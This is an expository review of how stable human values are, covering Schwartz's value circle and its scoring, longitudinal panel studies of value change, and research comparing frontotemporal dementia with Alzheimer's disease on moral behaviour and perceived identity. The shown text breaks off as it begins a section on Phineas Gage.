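# How Stable Human Values Are Under Trauma, Illness and Unusual Upbringing

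## What values are, how they are measured and how much they ordinarily change

Psychologists use the word "values" for broad goals or standards that a person treats as important across situations and over time, such as the welfare of others, security or achievement. Values are broader than a wish for a particular thing and last longer than a mood. Dementia, brain injury, psychosis, addiction, war and a childhood spent in an institution can all leave a person behaving very differently from before, or from other people. Researchers in ethics, psychology and psychiatry want to know whether such a person has come to care about different things or has lost some of the abilities people use to pursue what they care about.

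In a hypothetical case, a retired teacher cooks a Sunday meal for a widowed neighbour for twenty years, then has a stroke and stops. Her family say that her values have changed, but they could mean several things by this.

### Four meanings of a change in values

The teacher may have changed her mind about what matters. When her daughter asks about the neighbour, she says that looking after people next door no longer seems worth much to her, and a week later, after thinking it over, she stands by that answer. In this case her endorsed values, the ones she affirms on reflection, have changed. Or she may still affirm everything she used to and be ashamed of herself, but stay in her chair because nothing moves her to get up. Then it is her motives that have changed. A motive is whatever moves a person to act, whether or not the person approves of it.

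It is also possible that she cares as much as ever and only her behaviour has changed. She may mean to cook but lose track of the days, or be unable to keep the steps of a recipe in order. Or she may have lost norm knowledge, which is knowledge of what people hold to be right or wrong, and no longer realise that anyone would mind if she dropped a standing promise without a word. A person can also keep norm knowledge but stop caring. She might say, correctly, that it is unkind to leave an old man without his dinner, yet hardly be troubled by it.

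Behaviour is the easiest of the four to observe but the hardest to interpret. Steinert (2023), in *Psychology and Value*, takes up the psychologist Kurt Lewin's point that values guide the choice of concrete goals but are not such goals themselves, since nobody ever finishes being fair or loyal. One value can therefore lead to quite different conduct when circumstances change. If the teacher can no longer stand at a stove and telephones her neighbour every evening instead, she has changed her behaviour to keep acting on the same value.

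### Competence, and why false belief belongs to it

Competence covers the abilities that help a person pursue any goal, good or bad: memory, reasoning, planning, self-control and accurate belief.

Accurate belief is on the list because people act on both their values and their beliefs about the facts. Suppose the teacher mistakenly comes to believe that her neighbour died in the spring. She stops cooking for him, and perhaps takes flowers to the cemetery, though she may care about him as much as before. One could test this by correcting the belief. If she sees him at his window and starts cooking for him again, the false belief was why she stopped.

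*A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) defines values as beliefs, closely tied to feeling, about which goals are desirable. The beliefs that count towards competence concern matters of fact, but the two kinds are not always easy to tell apart. A man may value religious tradition because he thinks God commands it, and if he stops believing that, he may stop valuing the tradition too. The rule can also be abused, because for almost any strange act one can invent a false belief that would make the act fit the person's old values. Anyone who reasons like that will never find a changed value. A false belief explains the act only if there is separate evidence that the person holds it, and if the old values together with that belief would have led to the act.

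Self-control is hard to classify for a different reason. When people drink or spend against their own judgement, their desire may have grown stronger, which is a change of motive, or their ability to restrain it may have weakened, which is a loss of competence. The two can look the same to an observer.

### Ten values in a circle

Most researchers who study whether values change use a list drawn up by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) derives ten basic values, each with its own goal, from three requirements of human survival: the biological needs of individuals, coordination between people, and the welfare and survival of groups.

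| Group | Value | Central goal |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to |
| Conservation | Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion |
| Conservation | Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break social rules |
| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self |
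| Self-enhancement | Power | Control over people and resources |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Personal success by social standards |
| Between self-enhancement and openness | Hedonism | Pleasure |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge |
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Independent thought and action |

Values next to each other in this order are compatible, and because self-direction also adjoins universalism, the list forms a circle. Achievement sits beside power because working for personal success often brings status as well, and opposite benevolence because the same work tends to get in the way of helping a colleague. Two dimensions summarise the arrangement, one running between self-enhancement and self-transcendence and the other between conservation and openness to change. Schwartz found the same basic structure in samples from 67 countries.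 *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012), drawing on findings from 82 countries, reports that individuals differ a great deal in which values they put first, but that the average ordering is similar in most societies.

The circle predicts how changes in different values should be related. If a person really comes to care more about security, they should also tend to care more about tradition and conformity, and less about stimulation and self-direction. Most of the studies of value change that Steinert reviews found this pattern. Unrelated changes would look more like confused or careless answering.

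### How the questionnaire scores a person

Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire measures people's values without mentioning the word. In the 21-item version that the European Social Survey adopted in 2002, an interviewer reads out short descriptions of people. One person finds it very important to help those around her and care for their well-being, and another wants to be rich and own expensive things. After each description, respondents say how much the person is like them, on a six-point scale from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". The format suits people with little schooling, who struggle with the abstract terms in Schwartz's older survey. Schwartz and his colleagues simplified the wording until eleven-year-olds in Uganda, Canada and Israel understood every item.

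The scoring rules come from the scale's documentation by GESIS, a German social science institute. The researcher reverses the answers so that 6 means "very much like me", then averages the items for each value (three for universalism, two for each of the others). Finally, the researcher subtracts the person's average over all 21 items from each value's score.

Suppose Anna gives 5 and 6 to the benevolence portraits and 2 and 3 to the power portraits, and averages 4 over the whole questionnaire. Her raw scores are 5.5 for benevolence and 2.5 for power, and subtracting her overall average gives centred scores of +1.5 and −1.5. Ben answers every item exactly one point lower, so his raw scores are 4.5 and 1.5, his overall average is 3, and his centred scores are the same as Anna's. Ben appears to care less than Anna about helping people if we compare raw scores, but the centred scores imply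 that they have identical priorities and Ben just gives lower ratings overall. Schwartz defends centring because he thinks behaviour depends on trade-offs between values. For example, going to church may express tradition and conformity at the expense of hedonism and stimulation, so it depends on how much a person cares about the first two values compared with the other two.

Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, argue against always centring scores, because a person's average rating can carry real information. People who give low ratings to everything may be less guided by values than others are. This objection is particularly relevant to illness. If Ben had answered like Anna before he fell ill, and afterwards cared somewhat less about everything, his centred scores would show no change. Centred scores also have to balance around zero,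 so when one value rises, others must fall, whether or not the person cares less about them. This arithmetic creates part of the opposition between values in centred data, so only the position on the circle of the values that fall tests the theory.

A more basic worry is that people may pay lip service. Someone who has kept their norm knowledge and lost their concern for others could still give all the approved answers. Schwartz replies that in studies from Finland and Israel a tendency to present oneself favourably was unrelated to reported values, and that the scores go with real conduct, including voting, choice of occupation and delinquency. The links with any single kind of act can be very weak, however. Among the 54,673 people in 29 countries whom the European Social Survey interviewed in 2012, GESIS gives a correlation of 0.06 between benevolence and doing voluntary work. (A correlation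 of 1 means that two measures rank people identically, and 0 that they are unrelated.)

Two or three items are also not many to base a score on. In the same survey, Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how well the items for one value agree with each other, ranges from 0.40 for tradition to 0.72 for achievement. GESIS explains that Schwartz chose items to cover the breadth of each value, which lowers their agreement. Even so, one person's score on one day contains a good deal of noise.

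### How much adults ordinarily change

Researchers who follow the same adults for years report two main quantities. Rank-order stability is how well people keep their position relative to one another, measured as the correlation between their scores on two dates. Mean-level change is the rise or fall of the group's average. The average can change while the rank order stays the same, as when everybody in a town comes to value security one point more. If half the town moves up a point and the other half moves down a point, the rank order can change even though the average does not.

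The most useful baseline is a Dutch study, *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022), which followed 1,599 people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, through seven surveys between 2008 and 2020. The surveys used Milton Rokeach's older list of value words, from which Leijen and colleagues derived measures of nine of Schwartz's ten values, all but tradition. The rank-order correlation averaged 0.53 between consecutive surveys, which were one to three years apart, and 0.44 over the full twelve years. Over those twelve years, self-direction was the most stable value (0.48) and power the least (0.38). The youngest generation, born from 1980 onwards, had the least stable values, with a correlation of 0.34.

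They also compared each person's ranking of the nine values in 2008 with the same person's ranking in 2020. The median correlation was 0.70, so the typical respondent kept much the same priorities. A quarter of the sample had correlations of 0.47 or below. The lowest was −0.97, an almost complete reversal that could as easily reflect careless answers as a real change in values. The sample included only people who had answered all seven surveys. They made up just 24 per cent of the original panel and were older on average than the rest, so the figures may overstate how stable Dutch people's values are.

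*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) analyzes two German panels that ran for longer. One followed 242 highly educated supporters of the peace movement from 1999 to 2017. The other surveyed 7,833 people from the general population between 1990 and 2016, though most took part for only some of those years. From one wave to the next, scores on the four groups of values correlated between 0.48 and 0.69 among the peace movement supporters and between 0.32 and 0.72 in the general population.

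Average scores also changed, mostly before the age of about forty. In the general population, between the early twenties and the mid forties, self-transcendence rose by about 0.3 of a standard deviation (SD, the usual spread of scores in a group) and conservation by about 0.6, while openness to change fell by about 0.7. The conservation figure is somewhat doubtful because it is based on two items, a happy partnership and having children, which people may well rate higher once they have them. Among the activists, who answered a questionnaire closer to Schwartz's own, conservation rose by about 0.4 SD in eighteen years. Their openness to change dipped in their thirties and then returned to its earlier level.

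The drift is slower across adults of all ages. Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, returned to the Dutch panel with a much larger sample of 10,860 people aged 25 to 70. Universalism changed fastest on average, rising by 0.021 SD a year, while stimulation and achievement each fell by 0.015 SD a year. Even at the fastest rate, a shift of half an SD would take more than twenty years, so an illness or a war that caused one within months would be changing values far faster than they ordinarily change.

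Both studies also divide the variation in scores roughly evenly between lasting differences between people and differences between one person's answers at different dates. Steady individual trends account for only about 1 to 2 per cent of the variation in the Dutch data and 3 to 10 per cent in the German. Most of the remaining variation within individuals is movement up and down around a person's usual level, and neither study can distinguish a real but temporary shift from an answer the person would have given differently the next morning. Smallenbroek and Stanciu's description of all the variation within individuals as value change therefore seems too strong.

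People seem to hold more firmly to the values they care about most. In *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024) measured 20 narrower values in 2,875 Australian adults twice, two years apart, by having them repeatedly pick the most and least important item from sets of five. The average correlation between the two measurements was 0.55, compared with 0.75 for personality traits, although twin studies find values and traits about equally heritable. The researchers then used quantile correlations, which estimate how closely two sets of scores are related at a chosen point in the distribution. For power over resources, the overall correlation was 0.57, but it was 0.25 at the 20th percentile of importance and 0.92 at the 80th. Seventeen of the 20 values broadly followed this pattern of higher correlations at higher importance.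 Across all 20, the average at the 80th percentile was 0.77, slightly above the 0.74 for traits.

Benevolence and security were the exceptions. For benevolence, which means caring for people close to one, the correlation was 0.50 at both the 20th and 80th percentiles. These exceptions matter because the two values were the most important in the sample overall, and people most want to know whether concern for others survives. Lake and colleagues suggest that social pressure leads nearly everyone to act benevolently whatever they privately care about, so acting on the value does less to entrench it. The high ratings may also contribute. When almost everybody rates a value highly, small changes are enough to alter how people rank relative to one another, which lowers the correlation even though nobody has stopped caring. Percentiles here compare people with one another, so a person at the 80th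 percentile for power may still rank it well below friendship.

### Correcting for measurement error

Noise in the answers makes people look less stable than they are, and a simple correction shows by how much. Suppose that a questionnaire is equally reliable at two dates and that its errors on the two occasions are unrelated. Then:

observed correlation = true stability × reliability

Reliability here is the correlation between two surveys that we would observe if nobody's values had changed. In the Dutch panel, the correlation between consecutive surveys was 0.53. If hardly anyone's values changed over so short a gap, true stability was close to 1 and the reliability is about 0.53. The observed correlation over twelve years was 0.44, so on that assumption true stability was 0.44 divided by 0.53, or about 0.83.

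The estimate of twelve-year stability assumes that the short-gap correlation falls below 1 mostly because of measurement error. The Dutch figures somewhat support this. The correlation was about 0.54 between surveys one year apart and 0.525 between surveys three years apart, and it should have fallen much more if real changes had been accumulating. Extending that slight decline back to a gap of zero gives a reliability of about 0.55 and a twelve-year stability of 0.80, which is very close to the earlier estimate.

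The weakness of this correction is that some people's values do change within a year or two, and any such change means that true twelve-year stability is below 0.83. Smallenbroek and Stanciu cite shorter studies in which values correlated 0.75 over six weeks and 0.56 over one to two years. Dividing by 0.75 instead gives a twelve-year stability of 0.59. But the 0.75 comes from other questionnaires and samples, and a correction should use the reliability of the questionnaire that produced the data. Still, the fall from 0.75 to 0.56 suggests that a good part of the disagreement between surveys a year apart is not measurement error.

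The measured change could consist of temporary shifts. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 25 experiments that tried to change people's values and concluded that such change is possible. It also describes how a passing cue can bring a value to mind, so that a person asked straight away rates it as more important. Only one of the experiments included a follow-up after three months, so it is unclear how long the effects last. If values are defined as what a person treats as important over time, a shift that fades within weeks is not a change of values, and the higher estimate is the better guide to lasting change. A figure nearer 0.6 is more suitable if every real fluctuation counts as change.

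The correction also assumes that people answer as reliably at the end of a study as at the beginning. Priorities were slightly less stable in the oldest Dutch generation than among the baby boomers. The difference was not statistically significant, but Leijen and colleagues raise the possibility that cognitive decline may have made some of the older respondents understand the questions less reliably. Such a decline can lower the correlation even when people's values have not changed.

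## Frontotemporal dementia and Alzheimer's disease

People with dementia often struggle with questionnaires like Schwartz's, so researchers learn about their values mainly from relatives, medical and police records, and interviews about moral problems. Much of this work compares Alzheimer's disease, which usually damages memory first, with frontotemporal dementia, whose most common form first damages a person's behavior and feeling for others.

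### What each disease damages first

Alzheimer's disease begins in and around the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe that people need to form new memories. Patients first forget recent events, and later lose language, reasoning and their sense of place. Frontotemporal dementia damages the frontal lobes and the front of the temporal lobes, often in middle age. Some forms mainly affect language, but the behavioural variant changes how patients treat other people. *Frontotemporal Dementia, Where Do We Stand?* lists six features of this variant: disinhibition, apathy, loss of empathy, changed eating habits, repetitive behaviour and impaired executive functions, such as planning and switching between tasks. A diagnosis requires three of these features.

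In *Artistic craving in fronto-temporal dementia*, Ana, a doctor, describes her partner Patrick, a physiotherapist she had known as attentive and gentle. At 53 he began to talk endlessly, make sexual jokes, drink more and neglect himself. Soon after his diagnosis, one of his patients accused him of inappropriate behaviour. By then his command of words and executive functions were declining, but his visual and spatial abilities were intact.

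If one disease removed concern for others but spared memory and reasoning, and another did the reverse, neuropsychologists would call the pair a double dissociation. The pair would be stronger evidence than either case alone that concern and memory depend on different parts of the brain. If we knew only of Alzheimer's patients who forget their grandchildren's names but are still kind to them, kindness might just need less of the brain than memory does, and so outlast it in any disease. A disease that removes kindness first would rule out this explanation.

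Frontotemporal dementia and Alzheimer's disease are probably the closest thing to a double dissociation between values and competence, but neither fits the pattern perfectly. Memory is relatively well preserved in frontotemporal dementia, as *The neurobiology of moral sense* points out, but other abilities are not. In *Impairments in knowledge of social norms in presymptomatic, prodromal, and symptomatic frontotemporal dementia*, De Boer, van den Berg and colleagues (2024) tested 34 patients with the behavioural variant and 56 healthy people. On a task that requires joining numbers and letters in alternating order, the patients took 165 seconds on average and the healthy group took 67.

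In *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases*, Capitani, Lozzi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 17 studies and concluded that Alzheimer's patients typically still recoil from harming someone directly. This suggests that concern for others survives. The studies tested moral judgements and emotions such as pity, but did not have patients rank what they care about, so they provide little evidence about whether achievement, tradition or the other values in Schwartz's circle also survive.

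### Which losses make someone seem a different person

Strohminger and Nichols (2015) recruited 248 relatives of patients through online support groups and asked them which losses had made the patient seem like somebody else. About three quarters were describing a spouse or partner, and most saw the patient every day. Seventy-six patients had frontotemporal dementia, 114 had Alzheimer's and 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which served as a comparison because it mainly destroys control of the muscles. The relatives had first noticed symptoms an average of eight years earlier.

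Each relative rated the severity of symptoms typical of the patient's disease. They also rated how much the patient had changed on a list of traits, from −2 (shows the trait much less) to 2 (shows it much more). The main analysis used 30 of these traits. A separate group of people had rated 15 of them as the most relevant to morality, including honesty, loyalty, generosity and compassion, and the other 15 as the least relevant, including curiosity, humour, energy and intelligence. The relatives answered four further questions about how much the patient's identity seemed to have changed, and one about how much the illness interfered with daily life.

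| Average answer | ALS | Alzheimer's | Frontotemporal dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative still knows who the patient is (1 to 5) | 4.59 | 3.77 | 3.41 |
| Patient is the same person underneath (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 3.37 | 2.99 |
| Changes are deep, not superficial (0 to 100) | 54.0 | 75.1 | 80.6 |
| Patient seems like a stranger (1 to 4) | 1.41 | 2.02 | 2.30 |
| Illness impairs daily functioning (1 to 5) | 4.05 | 3.81 | 3.92 |

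Frontotemporal dementia changed perceived identity the most, followed by Alzheimer's disease and then ALS, although the three diseases disrupted daily life about equally. The difference between the two dementias was 0.45 SD, less than half the 1.05 SD difference between Alzheimer's and ALS. Alzheimer's patients therefore also seemed considerably changed, more than we would expect if the disease impaired only their memory and reasoning.

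Strohminger and Nichols used a structural equation model to separate the effects of different losses. This kind of model estimates how strongly each predictor goes with an outcome when the others stay fixed, and allows for measurement error. Moral change had a coefficient (β) of 0.73, meaning that a rise of one SD in moral change went with a rise of 0.73 SD in perceived identity change. The β for aphasia, the loss of language, was 0.15. Memory loss had a β of −0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and depression, movement problems, length of illness and change in the non-moral traits had no measurable effect either. Together the predictors accounted for 65 per cent of the variation in perceived identity change.

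Moral change was also the only significant predictor within each dementia. Among the frontotemporal patients, a measure combining antisocial behaviour, apathy, reduced empathy and reduced inhibition had a β of 0.80. Among the Alzheimer's patients, change in moral traits had a β of about 0.5 (the article gives both 0.52 and 0.56). The result for memory is less certain in this group, because memory loss had a β of 0.28 (p = 0.097) and a sample of 114 is too small to rule out a moderate effect. These patients also have the worst memory loss.

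Relying on one person for every answer is also a problem. A wife who has grown bitter may rate her husband as both less kind and less himself, which would inflate the link between moral change and perceived identity change. Strohminger and Nichols found that patients who had changed morally also had worse relationships with their relatives, and that perceived identity change accounted for nearly all of this link. They also tested the reverse order, in which a worsening relationship makes the patient seem like somebody else, and got weaker estimates. But a survey taken at a single date cannot establish which came first.

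Relatives' reports of traits are also uncertain evidence about values. A relative who says a man has become less generous is describing his behaviour, and perhaps guessing at his motives, but may not know which values he would endorse on reflection.

### Crime and breaches of social norms

Records of patients' behaviour support what their relatives reported. Liljegren, Landqvist Waldö and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Neuropathologically Confirmed Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease…*, read the medical records of 220 Swedish patients whose diagnoses pathologists had confirmed by examining their brains after death. They counted behaviour as criminal if it broke the law or could have had legal consequences. They counted it as socially inappropriate if it would have had no legal consequences but was improper or out of character. They left out physical aggression, which they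 had covered in an earlier study.

Criminal behaviour appeared in the records of 50 of the 119 patients with frontotemporal dementia (42.0 per cent) and 15 of the 101 with Alzheimer's (14.9 per cent). Socially inappropriate behaviour appeared in 74.8 per cent of the frontotemporal group and 56.4 per cent of the Alzheimer's group. Sixteen frontotemporal patients had stolen something and 22 had committed traffic offences, compared with two Alzheimer's patients for each offence. Among patients who offended, 82 per cent of those with frontotemporal dementia did so more than once, compared with 53 per cent of those with Alzheimer's.

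Much of the socially inappropriate behaviour in Alzheimer's may come from lost competence. Several Alzheimer's patients got into financial trouble because they forgot their monthly bills, whereas frontotemporal patients bought dilapidated property and sold it at a large loss, or blackmailed younger relatives to cover their debts. Urinating or defecating in the wrong place was more common in Alzheimer's than in frontotemporal dementia (30 patients against 21), which Liljegren and colleagues attribute to incontinence and severe cognitive impairment. *Neurodegenerative Disorders in Criminal Offending and Cognitive Decline Among Aging Inmates* similarly attributes offences such as trespassing to memory loss and disorientation.

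The reviewers knew each patient's diagnosis as they read, and doctors who suspected frontotemporal dementia may have asked more questions about misconduct. But *Criminal minds in dementia* (Schroeter, Žuvela and Szabo, 2025) pooled 14 other studies and found a similar gap, with average rates of criminal behaviour of 53 per cent in the behavioural variant and 12 per cent in Alzheimer's. The studies defined crime very differently from one another, so the gap is more informative than either figure.

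Schroeter and colleagues also describe Finnish research that linked the medical records of about 90,000 people to police registers. In the four years before diagnosis, people with frontotemporal dementia committed more crime than the general population, as did people with Alzheimer's to a lesser extent. After diagnosis, crime fell by as much as half, to the level of the general population or below it. A plausible explanation is that relatives began to supervise the patients, who also lost the ability to drive, handle money or carry out a plan. The patients are unlikely to have started to care again as their brains deteriorated.

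### Whether patients' values have changed

Many patients still know the rules they break. When asked, several of the Swedish patients could say that their criminal behaviour was inappropriate, but they carried on and made excuses for it. *Assessing criminal responsibility and recidivism risk in the behavioral variant of frontotemporal dementia* (Karcher, Hamza and Jantzi, 2024) describes a man in Switzerland, in his forties and with no criminal record, who blackmailed a former business associate by email and made sexual advances to a member of the sports club he chaired. He told forensic psychiatrists that he had known his acts were illegal and had put short-term profit ahead of the legal consequences. He gave this account a year later, when he had delusions and memory problems, so it is uncertain evidence of what he knew at the time. After another year he could no longer use a computer,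 and the psychiatrists judged him unlikely to reoffend.

De Boer and colleagues tested knowledge of social norms with 22 yes-or-no questions, such as whether it is acceptable to spit on the floor or to ask a coworker's age. On average, patients answered 15 correctly and healthy people 19. The patients' main error was to reject acceptable acts, such as wearing the same shirt twice in two weeks (5 out of 10, compared with 2 for healthy people). They did not approve of significantly more unacceptable acts (2 out of 12, compared with 1).

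This pattern suggests that patients apply rules too strictly, but a habit of answering "no" would produce the same pattern. Someone who answered "no" to everything would score 12 out of 22 and never approve of a violation. The patients were more likely than the other groups to give very few "yes" answers, so the test is only moderate evidence that they still know the norms.

Some patients also say that they value kindness. For *Moral reasoning through the eyes of persons with behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia* (2023), Antoniou, Hausermann and colleagues interviewed seven early-stage patients and seven healthy older people. Each interview took about 40 minutes and covered seven moral dilemmas, including whether to give repeated blood donations to keep a stranger alive and whether to save one's nephew or six strangers. The interviewer asked participants why they made each choice, how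 they felt about it, and what values they tried to live by.

The two groups made similar choices. Three patients and one healthy participant named kindness or something similar as their most important value, and one patient tried to be "as helpful as I can". Five patients said they would not break a rule to achieve a goal, while six healthy participants said they would. Antoniou and colleagues conclude that the patients' choices came from prosocial values and positive feelings, contrary to the common view that such patients are cold or antisocial.

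The interviews are good evidence that patients can still talk about kindness with approval, but weaker evidence that they care about it. All the choices were hypothetical, and the researchers did not compare the answers with how the patients behaved at home. Patients may have been repeating norms they had learned long ago. They accounted for 30 of the 33 times a participant could not properly explain an answer, but only 7 of the 39 times a participant imagined being in the situation. One patient called the decision to give blood a "no brainer" that "means nothing to me". It is unclear how much patients reflected before giving answers like this, so the answers may not express values they endorse.

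A minority of patients do seem to adopt new values and defend them. Miller (2001), in *Neuroanatomy of the self*, searched the records of 72 people with frontotemporal dementia for dramatic changes in political, social or religious values, and found them in seven, whose memory and language were intact. In six of the seven, the worst damage was in the right frontal lobe. Newswise's *Researchers Discover Mind's Key to Self-Image* (2001) describes two of Miller's patients. One, an estate agent, gave up designer clothes and French restaurants for cheap clothes and fast food, which may be only a change of taste. The other, a man with puritanical views about sex, became tolerant and experimental and urged his children to adopt his new philosophy. His case is hard to explain as lost self-control, because that alone would give him no reason to recommend the philosophy to his children.

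*Neuroanatomical and cellular degeneration associated with a social disorder…* (Ohm, Rhodes and colleagues, 2023) reports two similar cases. A man in his sixties came to revere pigs for their intelligence and sensitivity, and handed out pictures and figurines of them as he explained his beliefs to people. A woman of 57 became devoted to positivity and spirituality, had a slogan tattooed and wrote a book on the subject. She scored 30 out of 30 on a standard dementia screening test at her first visit, although more detailed tests revealed problems with planning and naming. She also showed little concern when a loved one died. Both patients acquired new goals that they affirmed and pursued for years, so the change in them went beyond losing an old value.

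Frontotemporal dementia most clearly changes patients' motives. Patients mostly keep their knowledge of norms, and many still say they hold their old values, though a few adopt quite different ones.

### Lost concern, lost inhibition or lost perception

A patient who praises kindness but behaves unkindly may have stopped caring about others. Or they may still care but be unable to stop themselves, or fail to notice what other people feel. Only the first would be a change in what the patient cares about, and the other two would be losses of competence.

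*Primary empathy deficits in frontotemporal dementia* (Baez, Manes and colleagues, 2014) provides the best evidence for lost concern for others. The researchers showed 37 patients and 30 healthy people scenes of deliberate and accidental harm, and also tested their executive functions, recognition of emotions and understanding of other minds. Patients did worse on several aspects of empathy. Most of these deficits seemed to depend on the other abilities tested, but reduced concern for the victim did not. With 37 patients, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of poor reasoning or self-control on that concern.

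Lost inhibition explains insults and food-grabbing well. It is a less convincing explanation for the man who blackmailed his former associate, since the blackmail took several deliberate steps. The psychiatrists in his case did conclude that he could not inhibit his behaviour, but mainly because blunted emotions had left him indifferent to the risks. *What Do We Mean by Behavioral Disinhibition in Frontotemporal Dementia?* describes "disinhibition" as an umbrella term for behaviours with different causes in the brain, so the label alone does not show that a restraint has failed.

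*Psychological and Cognitive Markers of Behavioral Variant Frontotemporal Dementia* suggests that patients may also look selfish because they have difficulty reading other people. A man who cannot see that his wife is frightened will not comfort her, however much he loves her. De Boer and colleagues' patients scored 36 out of 100 on a test of recognising emotions, compared with 60 for healthy people. One could test this explanation by telling the man that his wife is frightened and seeing whether he comforts her. The explanation does not easily account for the woman who was barely troubled by a death in her circle, since she did not need to read anyone's face to know that the death was bad news.

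Capitani and colleagues argue that patients with the behavioural variant consistently make utilitarian choices in moral dilemmas, such as agreeing to push one person to their death to save five, because the thought of doing it no longer upsets them. In one study they reviewed, such patients were more willing than Alzheimer's patients or healthy people to harm someone with their own hands, and showed less bodily arousal when they considered it. But "consistently" is too strong, because patients in another study they reviewed made normal choices, although 61.5 per cent of them felt "extremely good" about decisions that most people find painful. Antoniou and colleagues' patients also chose much as healthy people did.

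Some of the reviewed findings also point to a problem with reasoning. In two studies, patients were more lenient than healthy people towards someone who tried to harm another person and failed, but harsher towards someone who caused harm by accident. If patients had simply stopped caring about victims, we would expect them to be lenient about accidents too. Instead, they seem to judge by the outcome because they have trouble combining it with the person's intention. Lost concern is therefore probably only part of the explanation for most patients' behaviour, and the mixture of causes may differ between patients.

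The same review suggests that Alzheimer's patients fail in a different way. In one study, 25 patients did worse than healthy people in an interview about moral problems, and those with the poorest abstract and visuospatial reasoning did worst. Their scores were unrelated to their psychiatric or behavioural symptoms. They seem to have lost some of the competence needed to think the problems through.

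### The assumption of a good true self

Relatives may have a biased idea of who the patient really is. In *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014), George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe found that people tend to think everyone has a morally good self deep down. Participants who read about someone who had changed were more likely to say that the person's true self had emerged if the change was for the better. They judged this by their own values, so liberals and conservatives attributed different attitudes to the true self. Later work by Julian De Freitas and colleagues found the same tendency in Russia, Singapore and Colombia, and even among people with a low opinion of humanity.

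This could explain why moral change matters so much in Strohminger and Nichols's model. If a wife assumes that her husband is good underneath, she will conclude that the man who steals and insults people is not really him. In an experiment by the philosopher Kevin Tobia (2015), people read about a man who became either cruel or kind after a brain injury. They were more inclined to deny that he was the same person when he had become cruel, though the change was equally large in both versions. So the β of 0.73 may reflect how people think about identity more than what the disease does to patients.

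Strohminger and Nichols set out to measure perceived identity, so a bias in how people perceive identity would explain their result without refuting it. The bias affects the step from "he has become dishonest" to "he is not himself", but the claim that values or motives change depends only on the first judgment. Police registers support that claim without relying on anyone's theory of the true self. The Swedish records are a less independent check because many of the notes came from families. The bias alone also seems unlikely to explain why frontotemporal dementia looks worse than Alzheimer's, since relatives of both groups presumably share it.

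The objection is stronger against the claim that values survive in Alzheimer's disease. A daughter who believes her mother is still good underneath may see that goodness in every smile and blame the illness for every cruel remark. Her report that her mother is "still in there" would then be weak evidence. The tests of patients' own reactions to harm are more useful, although they involved small groups and invented situations.

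### Whether a person with Alzheimer's can still value

Philosophers disagree about whether someone with advanced memory loss can have values. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's who seemed extremely happy. She enjoyed sandwiches, painting and mystery novels, though she made no progress through the books. Dworkin imagined that, before she became ill, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening disease if she developed dementia. He asked whether doctors should treat her if she then caught pneumonia.

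Dworkin thought they should respect the document. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from critical interests, which concern what makes a person's life good as a whole. Critical interests are close to what psychologists would call endorsed values. Dworkin argued that a person needs a sense of their whole life to form or revise critical interests, and that Margo no longer had one. He concluded that her earlier convictions about how her life should go were the only ones she had, and that they still counted even though she had forgotten them. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objected that following the document sacrifices a contented woman to the opinions of someone who could not know what her life with dementia would be like.

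In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argued, against Dworkin, that people can value something without being able to survey their lives. People who value something, unlike people who merely want it, think it would be a mistake to stop caring about it, and their sense of their own worth often depends on living up to it. A loyal friend, for example, would not be delighted to stop caring about loyalty the way a smoker might be delighted to lose the craving for cigarettes.

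Jaworska's main example was Dr B, a retired scientist with Alzheimer's whom the psychologist Steven Sabat had studied. Dr B had serious problems with memory and finding words, but he took great pride in helping with Sabat's research, which he saw as proper scientific work. He dismissed the games at his day centre as "filler". He seems to have kept a value that had guided his career, and he could apply it to a new situation, but he had lost much of the ability to act on it unaided. Jaworska concluded that carers should help such patients live by their values, much as one might help someone who can no longer walk get where they want to go.

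Jaworska's argument weakens Dworkin's reason for tying values to memory. A man with frontotemporal dementia may no longer care about the people in his life even though he remembers all of it, while Dr B still cared about science and could remember much less. The argument does not settle what to do about Margo, because Jaworska accepted that the capacity to value things in this sense eventually disappears, and Margo may already have lost it.

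Memory may still matter in another way, because a value has to last. If Dr B had cared about research on Monday but not on Tuesday, we would have little reason to call it one of his values. But he would not need to remember Monday's opinion as long as he reached the same one whenever the question came up. Researchers could check this by asking patients the same questions on different days, which would also help to distinguish a lasting commitment from a polite answer to an interviewer.

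## Injury to the prefrontal cortex in childhood and adulthood

Frontotemporal dementia spreads gradually through the brain, so a patient's concern for others, self-control and reasoning often decline together. But an accident, a tumour or a burst blood vessel can destroy one part of the frontal lobes and leave the rest of the brain working for decades. These injuries can happen at any age, so researchers can compare people who already had ordinary values with people injured before they could acquire any. Most of this research is on the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes.

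### Phineas Gage

In September 1848 Phineas Gage, a 25-year-old railway foreman in Vermont, was packing blasting powder into a hole when it exploded. The blast drove an iron rod over a metre long through his left cheek and out of the top of his head. He spoke within minutes and lived for nearly twelve more years.

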